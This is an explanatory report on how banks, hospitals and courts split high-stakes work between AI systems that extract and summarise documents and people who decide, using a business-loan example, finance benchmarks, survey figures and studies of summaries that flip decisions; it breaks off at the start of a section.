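# Dividing high-stakes decisions between AI that prepares information and people who decide

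## What is divided between the AI and the person?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to a request. Banks, hospitals, courts and public offices now use it to read documents, pull out facts and write summaries, while a person decides whether to lend, which treatment to give, how to rule or whether to pay a benefit. These decisions are high-stakes because someone can lose their business, health or liberty if the person deciding makes a mistake.

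The common description of this arrangement, that the AI prepares and the person decides, combines several different tasks, and some of the AI's tasks already shape the outcome. Engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models existed, when they had to decide which jobs in a cockpit or control room to give to a machine. They call this problem function allocation, and one of their frameworks suits document work well.

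### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four classes: information acquisition (gathering data), information analysis (working out what the data mean), decision and action selection (choosing what to do), and action implementation (doing it). A single system can automate each function to a different degree, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so an organisation has to choose a level for each one.

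The degrees are easiest to see in decision selection. Software can list every option for a person to choose from, cut the list to a few, or put forward a single option for approval. It can also carry out the option it selects unless somebody objects in time, or act first and report afterwards. The person's part shrinks from choosing among open options to not objecting, yet a manager could describe most of these arrangements as keeping a person in charge.

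Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. They therefore judged a design mainly by its effect on human performance, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and how serious the consequences could be. A bank officer who used to read a borrower's accounts may now read what an AI has written about them. Noticing errors in that text is a different job from reading the accounts, and an officer may be good at only one of them.

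The framework is still in use, though it has critics. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) credits it with shaping decades of empirical work, but objects that it addresses what the machine should do and not what the human and the machine should achieve together. The objection has some force here, because the four stages help show where work passes between the AI and the person but not whether that division works. Two banks could assign the same stages to AI and still reach different decisions if one gives its officers the source documents and an afternoon to read them, while the other gives them a memo and ten minutes.

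*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) applies the stages to office work. Dashboards and reports automate the presentation of information, and software that does calculations or searches large volumes of text for patterns automates its analysis. The paper classifies tools that recommend a course of action as decision automation, even when a person makes the final decision.

### A business loan, step by step

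In an invented example, a company that makes food packaging asks its bank for a five-year loan. It sends three years of accounts, its existing loan agreement, the lease on its factory and the contract with its largest customer. AI can already do much of the work that follows. According to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), an article for lawyers who advise lenders, AI tools review financial statements, summarise borrowers' documents and help draft credit memoranda, often before the credit committee meets. They also flag problems with covenants, which are promises in a loan agreement, such as keeping debt below a set multiple of earnings.

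| Step in the loan | Term | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software collects the files and sorts them by type | Document intake | Information acquisition |
| Debt, earnings and contract dates go into the bank's template | Extraction | Information acquisition, shading into analysis |
| A long contract becomes a paragraph | Summarising | Information analysis |
| Figures and summaries become a credit memo | Synthesis | Information analysis |
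| The memo proposes an amount, a price and conditions | Recommendation | Decision selection |
| An officer approves, changes or refuses the loan | Decision | Decision selection |
| The bank releases the money | Payment | Action implementation |

These steps are less clearly separated than the table shows. Extraction means pulling specific facts or figures out of documents. A contract's end date is simple to extract, and anyone can check it against the page. Earnings are harder because lenders often use EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), and borrowers often ask to "add back" costs that they regard as one-off. Suppose the packaging company would owe £3 million in total after the new loan and reports EBITDA of £1 million, so its debt is 3 times its earnings. If it adds back £250,000 of restructuring costs, EBITDA rises to £1.25 million and the ratio falls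 to 2.4. The loan would then meet a bank limit of 2.75 only if the bank accepted the adjusted figure.

Copying £1 million from the accounts is extraction, but accepting the add-back requires a judgement about whether the cost will recur. If the template has only a single box for EBITDA, the officer can't tell that anyone made that judgement. Legal 500 imagines a senior banker in the traditional credit committee questioning creative add-backs.

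Summarising a document requires choosing what to leave out. Suppose the customer contract is 60 pages long, covers 40% of the company's sales, runs for six years and allows the customer to leave on 90 days' notice. A summary could accurately describe a six-year supply agreement with the company's largest customer but omit the notice clause, and the officer may then lend against income that could disappear within three months. That omission is a material error, meaning a mistake or omission large enough to change the decision. The same summary might be fine for a logistics manager who wants to know the delivery terms.

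Which facts matter depends on the decision as well as the document. Whoever writes the summary has to choose facts based on some idea of what will affect the decision, and so has already exercised part of the judgement that formally belongs to the credit officer. This problem predates AI, since credit officers have long relied on memos from junior analysts, who also leave things out. AI changes how the facts are selected.

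Synthesis combines extracted facts and summaries from several sources into one account for a decision-maker. It involves choosing the order and weight of the facts and reconciling sources that disagree, such as a lease and accounts that show different rents. A memo that opens with rising sales and reaches the dependence on one customer on page four can leave a very different impression from one that opens with the dependence, even if both contain the same facts. Legal 500 argues that a good credit memo explains why the deal makes sense and which risks matter, and warns that a machine-written memo may turn out "accurate but uninflected, comprehensive but unweighted". If the AI doesn't weigh the facts, the officer has to, perhaps without time to do it well, but if it does, it has already done some of the officer's thinking.

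A recommendation is a statement of what should be done, not of what the documents contain. "Debt is 2.4 times earnings" reports a calculation, and "approve the loan" is a recommendation. Many sentences in credit memos fall in between. For example, "leverage is acceptable" reads like a finding, but it includes a judgment that the borrower has met a standard. A bank that doesn't want its AI to make recommendations needs a rule for such sentences.

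The decision is the step that commits the bank. The four-stage model puts recommendation and approval in the same class, at different degrees of automation, but an officer can easily reject a recommendation, whereas undoing an approved loan may be expensive or impossible. Payment then takes almost no judgement, and computers have handled it for decades, but it is also hard to reverse. A step that requires little thought can still do serious damage if it goes wrong, so both factors matter when deciding whether to delegate it.

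Decisions in other fields go through similar steps. In a hospital, software might summarise a patient's record and suggest a diagnosis before a doctor chooses the treatment and a pharmacy dispenses it. In a court, it might summarise the filings and draft a ruling for a judge to adopt or rewrite.

### How a language model writes a summary

The systems that write these summaries are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To summarise the customer contract, the bank's software feeds the model the text of the contract together with an instruction, such as a request for 200 words for a credit officer. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the summary is complete.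 If *x* stands for the contract and the instruction, and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the summary, then the probability of the whole summary is a product of one term per token:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Every term in the formula depends on the contract, which is why summaries usually resemble their sources. But the formula doesn't require each statement in the summary to follow from the contract. Developers train models further on good examples and on ratings of their answers, which makes accurate and useful text more probable but doesn't guarantee it.

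Where the contract is silent or unclear, the model can therefore fill the gap with patterns from its training text. If most supply contracts renew every year, "renews annually" is a likely phrase even when this contract has no renewal clause. An early mistake can also spread, because later tokens depend on the ones already written. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance for 2026 from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, defines them as cases in which a model generates inaccurate or misleading information and presents it as fact.

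Summaries can also omit important material because of a length limit, or because the model selects material based on its general training when the instruction does not supply the bank's own lending criteria. With long files, many systems first search the file and pass the model only the passages that best match the request, so the notice clause may never reach the model. FINRA's definition does not obviously cover this kind of failure, because a summary can omit the notice clause without containing a false sentence. An officer who checked each sentence of such a summary against the contract would find no errors.

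As safeguards, some developers have the model work through the problem before it answers, or compare its draft with the source in another pass. Some attach a page reference to each figure, or leave the arithmetic to ordinary code. Page references help reviewers catch invented figures, because they can check each figure against the cited page. They help less with omissions, because a missing clause has no reference. To find one, a reviewer has to go back to the source with the decision in mind.

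### Where firms draw the line today

Financial firms use generative AI most visibly to prepare information. FINRA (2025) sorts its member firms' uses into 14 types, including separate ones for drafting, analysis, and summarising and extraction. It reports that summarising and extraction is the top use, though this type combines two tasks that fail in different ways. The finding is based on a survey of firms and conversations with other regulators. It concerns brokerage firms, so it is only indirect evidence about bank lending.

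Britain has more detailed figures. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey on the subject, on 26 October 2026. It covers 196 firms, 86% of which use AI. Generative AI makes up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

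The survey also asked about agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps, sometimes without approval of each step. Only 105 firms answered this more detailed part. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of them had deployed agents, and the same share used agents for decision support. In the same group, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported broad autonomy, meaning agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. These categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

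Firms are even more cautious about actions that are hard to reverse. Sixteen per cent used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to in the following year. At most 9% used or planned to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on a *Financial Times* report.

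These numbers need some care because the sample is small and the firms reported on themselves. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the results describe the participating firms and not the whole sector, and that changes in the respondents and the questions complicate any comparison with the 75% of firms that reported using AI in 2024. A few large firms also account for much of the activity. The ten firms with the most systems, which Lewis Silkin describes as the top ten respondents, held 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material. The agent figures count firms, not decisions, so a bank with one cautious pilot counts the same toward the 80% as a bank with agents in every department.

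*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found a broadly similar pattern in a global survey of 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms as well as AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of the agent users were still running pilots. Four of the five most common uses were back-office functions, and process automation was the most common. Credit risk modelling, which need not involve generative AI, was less common at 54%. Seventy per cent of the firms named hallucinations and unreliable outputs as a leading risk, and 55% named the loss of human oversight.

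Another survey seems to conflict with this result. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. Much of the gap between that 93% and the British survey's 2% may be due to different meanings of "autonomy". An agent that acts within predefined rules is autonomous in an ordinary sense, and nearly half of the British firms that answered in full had such agents. The top category in the British survey covers only agents with much greater autonomy.

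The division between AI and people is also under pressure. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that the rise of agents led participants at its late 2025 meetings with banks and insurers to question the idea of a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each decision. Several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, which looks ahead to 2030 and beyond, expects retail finance to move from activity that people lead towards services that run continuously and that customers delegate.

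Even the current division is less clear than the survey figures suggest, because "decision support" is a broad category. Lewis Silkin describes agents in that role as recommending actions while people keep responsibility for deciding and executing. A bank could therefore report decision support whether its AI only copies figures into a template or proposes the loan, the price and the covenants. Legal 500 argues that AI may already influence risk ratings, pricing and collateral requirements in corporate lending, often without being formally included in the bank's credit policy.

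## How accurately do AI systems extract facts and figures?

AI systems are now good at finding a figure that a document states plainly. They are much less reliable when they have to decide which of several figures is right, or calculate a new one from many others. Most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing systems. Financial benchmarks mostly draw on the reports that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because anyone can check answers against them.

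Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) is especially useful because it scores nine kinds of work separately. Version 2 of this benchmark has 927 expert-reviewed questions, set at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. The published scores come from 450 questions that Vals AI, a model-testing company, keeps private so that developers can't tune their systems to them. The AI works as an agent that can search SEC filings and the web, query the documents it opens, look up share prices and use a calculator. It has two hours for each question.

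Three AI models then grade the answer against a list of weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", which cover facts or figures that a satisfactory answer must include, and an answer that fails one of them scores zero. If a question asked for six figures about the packaging company in the loan example, and total debt was the dealbreaker, an answer with five correct figures and the wrong debt would score zero, while an answer that missed only a minor figure would lose a few marks. This rule resembles the idea of a material error, so these scores are more relevant to lending than a plain count of correct statements.

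On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's test with 65.4%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 61.4%. Vals AI also measures how often an answer passes every check, and gives two figures for the best result, 50.9% and 55.8%, so the strongest system gave a complete and correct answer only about half the time. Vals AI has since replaced this test with version 2.1.

### From a stated figure to a financial model

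Scores fall steeply from easy work to hard work, but the average score doesn't show this. The table shows the best score for each kind of question. Different models lead in different rows, so no single system achieves all of these scores.

| Kind of question | What it requires | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Comparing results with forecasts and earlier guidance | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | Summarising and comparing sections of filings | 83.4% |
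| General quantitative | Extracting figures and calculating growth or ratios | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Relating share prices to news and to other companies | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | Following changes in definitions and reporting over several years | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | Reconciling official profit figures with a company's adjusted ones | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Putting several companies' figures on the same basis | 52.0% |
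| Precedents | Working out the prices paid in past takeovers, relative to earnings | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Building a valuation or takeover model in many steps | 34.5% |

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) no longer has a separate category for copying a single stated figure. The previous version, v1.1, included such questions, for example Salesforce's revenue in one quarter, and rated them easy, but Vals AI dropped the category when it made the test harder. Claude Opus 4.7 led v1.1 with 64.4% in June 2026 and scored 51.5% on version 2. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes data extraction as a narrow task that recent models have "largely saturated", but gives no figure for accuracy per field.

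Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) asks questions about long credit agreements, the kind of document the packaging company sends with its application. Vals AI has retired the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models from each other, although the best score in August 2026 was 73.2%. Ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys may account for some of the missing marks, but a lender can't assume that they do.

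Even a correct figure can come with a wrong explanation. One question in v1.1 asked how Netflix's repurchases of its own shares changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. The AI found the monthly totals in two annual reports and correctly calculated a 79% fall, from 5.48 million shares to 1.17 million. It then added that higher share prices had largely caused the fall. The share counts and prices in its own table contradict this, because they show that Netflix's spending also fell, from about $2.5 billion to $0.9 billion. At the 2024 prices, $2.5 billion would still have bought about 3.2 million shares. The answer key covered only the share counts and the percentage, so checking against it would not catch the mistake. In a credit memo, an officer who had checked the number might well believe the explanation too.

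Matching figures to the right definition is harder than finding them, because a filing may contain several correct figures that lead to different conclusions. American health insurers must refund customers if they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the plan. A question in version 2 asked whether the insurer Centene had to pay refunds in 2020 or 2025. The AI divided Centene's 2020 medical costs of $86.3 billion by its premium revenue of $100.1 billion and got 86.2%, just above the 85% threshold. It noted that adding service revenue to the denominator would have given 83.1%, below that threshold. Both calculations use figures from the filing, but only the first uses the definition in Centene's accounts.

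The AI answered "no" for the company as a whole, and the answer passed every check. The AI also explained that the rules apply to individual plans, and that Centene's accounts showed $238 million owed under those rules at the end of 2020. If a bank's template had a single box for "refund owed", entering "no" would leave out that debt.

Lenders face the same difficulty with EBITDA, as when the packaging company added back restructuring costs. The "adjustments" row of the table covers reconciling reported profit with adjusted profit, and the best system earned about 60% of the marks there. The best system earned about half the marks on precedents, which can also require EBITDA on a basis that suits the industry.

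Financial modelling combines all these problems in a long chain of calculations. Vals AI compares two attempts at a discounted cash flow model, which values a company by the cash it is expected to produce. Claude Opus 4.7 finished in 12 turns and passed most of the checks. GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model, took 34 turns, and its final numbers were close to the expected ones but not close enough to score. An officer might accept some of these near misses, since a 1% error in a valuation rarely changes a loan. But a small slip early in the chain can grow, and the final figure doesn't show where the error began.

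### Finding everything in a workbook

Spreadsheets make extraction harder because the relevant information may be in a comment, a hidden row, a cell's colour or another sheet. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests whether agents can find it. The benchmark has 70 requests, written by professionals in 13 fields, about complete workbooks or data files that together hold 2.18 million filled cells. The agent has up to an hour with the file and replies in text, so the test measures how well it can read a workbook rather than build one.

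Each task has about 11 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. More than half of the tasks require a complete list with nothing extra. Gemini 4 Argon again came first but passed only 38.3% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, and the median pass rate of the 20 configurations was 19.3%.

One published task closely resembles the example of the missing notice clause in the packaging company's contract. The task was to make a table of tenancies whose rent discounts were ending or whose tenants had a usable right to leave early. Muse Spark 1.3 correctly listed six tenancies with discounts ending but missed the three that qualified only because the tenant could leave. Those three were on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them. A landlord's bank would care about these three in particular because they put future rent at risk.

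GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when it found only three of the eight codes for housebound patients in a clinical data file. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong electrical cabinet because the right label appeared only in a diagram pasted into the workbook. In a fourth case, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products for release and stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another sheet gave that information and showed that only one product was cleared. A reader who trusted the model's statement would have had no reason to check the other sheet.

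These results exaggerate the difficulty of everyday spreadsheet work. The professionals started from workflows where AI had already failed them, and only six of the 70 tasks concern finance. The small number of tasks also leaves a standard error of up to 5.8 percentage points on the top score. The four failures are still informative because in each one the agent left out evidence that was in the file.

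### Where the errors come from

In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe such mistakes more systematically. Their benchmark has 7,500 questions about SEC filings, divided equally among questions on a single passage, comparisons of companies, and questions that follow one company over several years. From the wrong answers, they derived 13 types of error in four groups. The table summarises the groups, with invented examples from the packaging company's loan.

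| Group | What happens | Example in a loan file |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search misses the relevant passage, ranks it too low or surrounds it with irrelevant text | The notice clause never reaches the model |
| Generation | The answer contains something the source doesn't support, or contradicts the source | The memo mentions a renewal clause that doesn't exist |
| Financial reasoning | The answer contains a numerical error or mixes up periods | The template divides this year's debt by last year's earnings |
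| Comprehension | The model misreads the question or confuses two entities | The memo gives the parent company's debt as the borrower's |

A simple check against the source would miss some of these errors. One model found the right shares of revenue for two years, 70% and 65%, but swapped the years, so a fall appeared as a rise. A reviewer who confirmed only that both numbers appear in the filing would have missed the error. Another model attributed a different company's improving cash position to Cadiz, whose own cash position had deteriorated. A third invented two ratios that it could have calculated from the balance sheet, and the invented ratios showed the opposite trend.

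Poor retrieval can ruin an answer before the model starts writing. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the right passages, GPT-5 answered 43% to 44% of each kind of question correctly. In a smaller sample where a search tool had to find the passages, its best results were 26% for questions about single passages, 19% for questions tracking a company over time and 11% for questions comparing companies. A bank can avoid part of this problem by giving the model the whole loan file when it is short enough, though the model may still overlook relevant pages.

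The accuracy figures in *Fin-RATE* are out of date, since Jiang and colleagues tested none of the models that lead the newer benchmarks. The average score over all 17 models fell from 29% on single passages to 14% on tracking and 10% on comparisons, while human experts scored between 83% and 92% on the same questions. GPT-5's score did not fall, but the Finance Agent results suggest that stronger models still have difficulty combining documents. The best 2026 models lose about half the marks there when they have to make several companies' figures comparable.

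### What the hard tests leave out

A low score on a research benchmark such as *FrontierFinance* is weak evidence that a system can't copy figures. Finance experts wrote the benchmark's 220 requests and 11,543 yes-or-no checks, an average of more than 50 checks per request. The score is the share of checks that an answer satisfies. Among general models given the same tools, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 49.2%. A system made by Samaya, which also made the benchmark, scored highest overall, at 56.0%.

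The best scores ranged from 75.1% for questions about earnings announcements down to 40.9% for research on whole industries and 36.9% for finding companies that fit a description. Data extraction reached 59.5%, which seems low for a task that models are said to have largely saturated, but the extraction requests here are large. One covers the operating figures of three BP business segments over six years and has 76 checks, so an answer that leaves out one year fails many of them. Samaya's system met 80% of the essential checks on the easiest third of all requests, which includes questions such as how many employees US Steel has, and 37% on the hardest third.

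Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinAutoRubric* that many of the expert checklists in *FrontierFinance* also list facts that the request doesn't mention. In one request, for example, the user asks which medical device makers stand to gain or lose from the new US administration's policies, especially on tariffs. One of the checks for this request requires Becton Dickinson's quarterly sales. An answer that omits them is less complete than the expert's, but it isn't wrong. The score therefore mixes errors with differences of opinion about what belongs in a good answer.

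Lee and colleagues have AI agents write the checklists under rules set by experts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on their 100 research questions, with 77.3%, but came 34th on Finance Agent version 2, with 53.5%. On the research questions, it earned 70.3% of the marks for numbers, 68.6% for other facts and 86.5% for judgements. The judgement questions accept any well-supported conclusion, while the others have one expected value or method, so these scores don't show that AI is better at judgement than at extraction. An earlier OpenAI model wrote the checklists, and Lee and colleagues warn that models from the same family may benefit from similar habits.

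The software around the model also affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested several models with an ordinary web search and then with a set of financial tools that included direct access to SEC filings. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 33.0% to 45.0% and GPT-5.5's rose from 20.7% to 43.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at about 31%. A bank buying a document-reading product can therefore learn little about its accuracy from the name of the model inside it.

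None of these benchmarks measures how often a system fills in one box of a loan template correctly. A loan file is easier than most of the tests in one respect, because the bank already has the documents and knows which 20 or 30 facts it wants. But it can also be harder, because a small manufacturer may send scanned accounts, a lease with handwritten changes and unaudited management figures, whereas listed companies publish audited reports in a fairly standard digital form. A bank can get good evidence for such files only by comparing the AI's output, field by field, with correct values for its own documents.

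### Many fields in one file

Even very high accuracy per field leaves errors in many files, simply because each file has many fields. Suppose a template has 20 fields and the AI fills each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that the whole file is correct is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If an AI extracts each field with 99% accuracy and errors are independent, about 82% of files with 20 fields would be free of error. With 100 fields per file, about 37% would be. To get 95% of the 20-field files fully right, the AI would need an accuracy of about 99.74% per field.

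Errors are rarely independent. A bad scan can spoil every number on a page, and misidentifying the borrower can affect the whole template. With 20 fields per file and a 1% error rate per field, the expected number of errors in 1,000 files is 200, however they cluster. Those errors could affect 200 files, if each fell in a different file, or only 10, if every faulty file were wrong in all 20 fields. The share of clean files can therefore be anywhere from 80% to 99%, so the bank has to measure it directly.

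An average also doesn't show which fields are wrong. In another invented case, 17 simple fields such as names and dates are right 99.9% of the time, while adjusted EBITDA, total debt and the customer's notice period are each right 95% of the time. The average accuracy is about 99.2%, slightly better than the earlier 99%. But if the errors are independent, about 14% of files have a mistake in at least one of the three fields most likely to decide the loan, compared with 3% if every field were 99% accurate. Since systems do worst on figures that need interpretation, the uneven case is probably more realistic.

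The same arithmetic helps to interpret strict benchmarks. If a system met each of 11 criteria in *GDP.xlsx* independently 92% of the time, it would meet all of them in about 40% of attempts, which is close to Gemini 4 Argon's result. A system can therefore have a pass rate below 40% even if its answers are mostly right, though users would still receive a flawed answer about three times out of five.

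### Repeated attempts and repeated edits

A language model can produce different text each time it receives the same request, so it may get a task right once and wrong the next time. Vals AI runs each model three times, and Garre and colleagues use five attempts per task, but their headline scores are averages. An average of 38% could mean that a system always succeeds on 38% of tasks and always fails on the rest, or that it has a 38% chance of success on every task. In the first case, a bank could test the system to find out which tasks are safe to delegate, but in the second, none would be. If attempts were independent, even a system with a 90% chance of success on each one would get the same task right five times in a row only 59% of the time.

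Repetition does more damage when each attempt starts from the result of the last one. An AI that rewrites a credit memo over many drafts can introduce errors into parts nobody asked it to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers documents from 52 professional domains.

In the study, the AI makes a substantial change to a document and is then told to reverse it. For example, it splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect system would restore the original, so any difference is an error, and the test doesn't need a separate correct answer for every task. After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the best three models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted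 an average of 25% of the content.

A short trial would have missed most of this damage, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents were 96.8% intact after one round trip and 80.9% after ten. About 80% of the damage came from a few failures that each lowered the score by at least 10 points in a single round trip, rather than from small errors steadily adding up. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had such a failure in the first round trip, but 38% had at least one by the tenth. The weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader might notice from the document's length, while the stronger ones mostly altered it.

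Longer documents were damaged more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% of those of about 10,000 tokens. Irrelevant files in the same folder also increased the damage. Giving four models tools for reading, writing and running code did not help, though Laban and colleagues tested only a basic set-up.

The 25% figure probably overstates the problem for the best current systems. The newest models in the study date from March 2026, and the GPT family's score on this test had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in the preceding 16 months. The edits were also more demanding than most changes to a credit memo because they reorganised whole documents. The risk is greatest when software regenerates an entire document to change one line. A bank can reduce this risk by storing extracted figures in fixed fields and by working from the borrower's original documents for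 each new draft, not from the previous draft.

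## Do AI summaries keep what the decision depends on?

AI summaries usually support the same conclusion as the full document, but the exceptions are common enough to matter. In the most direct test in finance, plain AI summaries changed the conclusion in a quarter to a third of cases, though chance accounts for some of those changes. A summary can change the conclusion even when every figure in it is correct.

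### How a true summary can mislead

Besides inventing claims and omitting material facts, a summary can mislead by changing the emphasis or tone of the facts it keeps. Suppose the packaging company from the loan example sends its bank this half-year statement:

> Sales rose 12% to £5.6 million. Of the £600,000 increase, £400,000 came from one order that the customer does not expect to repeat. Profit rose 20% to £360,000, including a £100,000 gain from selling a warehouse. Orders for the next six months are 15% lower than a year ago. The company met its debt covenant after its bank raised the limit in March.

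An AI might summarize this as "Sales rose 12% to £5.6 million, profit rose 20% to £360,000, and the company met its debt covenant." All of this is true, but it leaves out that without the warehouse sale, profit fell by about 13%, from £300,000 to £260,000, and that without the one large order, sales rose only 4%. It also leaves out that orders are falling and that the company might have broken its covenant under the old limit. An officer who approved the loan based on the summary could reasonably have refused it after reading the statement.

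Each kind of failure could appear in a summary of this statement:

| Failure | Sentence in the summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Management expects growth to continue." | The statement contains no such forecast |
| Omission | "Profit rose 20% to £360,000." | The warehouse sale is missing |
| Change of emphasis | "Despite a slight dip in orders, the company had a strong half-year." | A 15% fall has become "slight", and the praise gets the main clause |

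Checking each sentence of the summary against the source would expose the invented forecast but not the omission, just as it would not expose the missing notice clause. A change of emphasis is hard to prove because two careful readers could disagree about whether a 15% fall is slight.

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of newborn intensive care, separately counts omissions, unsupported assertions (facts absent from the patient's record) and contradictions (where the record and the summary disagree). Clinicians helped design the list of items to score, and an AI judge compared human and AI summaries with the full record. The list makes omissions countable because the judge checks for every item, whether or not the summary mentions it.

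People can do the scoring too. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, three senior emergency physicians assessed ward round records for patients with acute poisoning without knowing whether an AI or a doctor had written them. They counted omissions, fabrications and inaccuracies such as wrong dates. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) also separated inaccuracies from hallucinations in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. Their study covered 100 emergency visits but used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old.

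Counting invented details and omissions separately is useful because reducing one can increase the other. A hospital that tells its AI to include only what the record clearly supports may get fewer invented details but more omissions. The counts still don't show which errors matter. A wrong admission time and a missing allergy each count as one error, but the missing allergy is much more likely to change the treatment.

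### Measuring decision flips

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how summaries affect the decision itself. The paper defines information fidelity as the degree to which a summary leads to the same decision as the full source would. A summary that leads to a different decision has caused a decision flip.

The documents came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They included 300 management discussions from quarterly filings, in which executives explain the company's results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives talk to investors. In the basic test, GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, reduced each document to 20 bullet points, which came to between 4% and 5% of its original length.

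Two other AI models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as the decision-makers. Each received either the full document or the bullet points and estimated how likely the company's share return over the next quarter was to be "bearish" (below −5%), "neutral" (−5% to +5%) or "bullish" (above +5%). Lee and colleagues averaged three runs and treated the most probable outcome as the decision.

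The flip rate is the share of documents for which the decision changes:

Flip rate = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[decision from summary *i* ≠ decision from source *i*]

*N* is the number of documents, and the bracket counts as 1 when the decisions differ and 0 when they match. A second measure, the total variation distance, shows how far the probabilities move even if the decision stays the same. If *p* stands for the probabilities based on the source and *q* for those based on the summary, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

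Distance = ½ × (|*q*(bearish) − *p*(bearish)| + |*q*(neutral) − *p*(neutral)| + |*q*(bullish) − *p*(bullish)|)

Suppose the full document leads to probabilities of 0.1 for bearish, 0.2 for neutral and 0.7 for bullish, while the summary leads to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The distance is

½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.4

The decision also flips, from bullish to neutral. But the two measures can disagree, because a flip rate alone can miss large changes and exaggerate small ones. If the summary had led to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the distance would be 0.2 but the decision would still be bullish. If the full document had left neutral and bullish almost tied, a tiny change could have flipped the decision.

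Language models can also give different answers to the same text, so some decisions would flip even without a summary. To estimate how many, Lee and colleagues had the decision models read the full documents again. The first row of the table shows the result, and the later rows show the results for several ways of producing a summary. All figures are averages over the two decision models.

| What the decision models received | Flips, filings | Distance, filings | Flips, calls | Distance, calls |
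|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 0.121 | 21.7% | 0.114 |
| A summary written to preserve context | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |
| The better-supported of two such summaries, after an audit | 19.5% | 0.096 | 19.9% | 0.106 |

Plain summaries caused more than four times as many flips as rereading did. All four of the summarising models that Lee and colleagues compared at least doubled the rereading rate, so the problem was not specific to GPT-5.4 mini. A lack of space did not fully explain it either. In a smaller test on 150 documents, they allowed between 5 and 40 bullet points, and flips remained well above the rereading rate even at 40.

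Models made the decisions in this study, so these rates can't be applied directly to a bank's human analysts. The models were told to use only the text they were given, whereas an analyst knows the company and its industry and so might ask about a missing caveat. But people also change their minds between readings, and the study didn't measure how often. Deciding on a loan is different from guessing next quarter's share price, which is hard to predict from any document.

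### The context that goes missing

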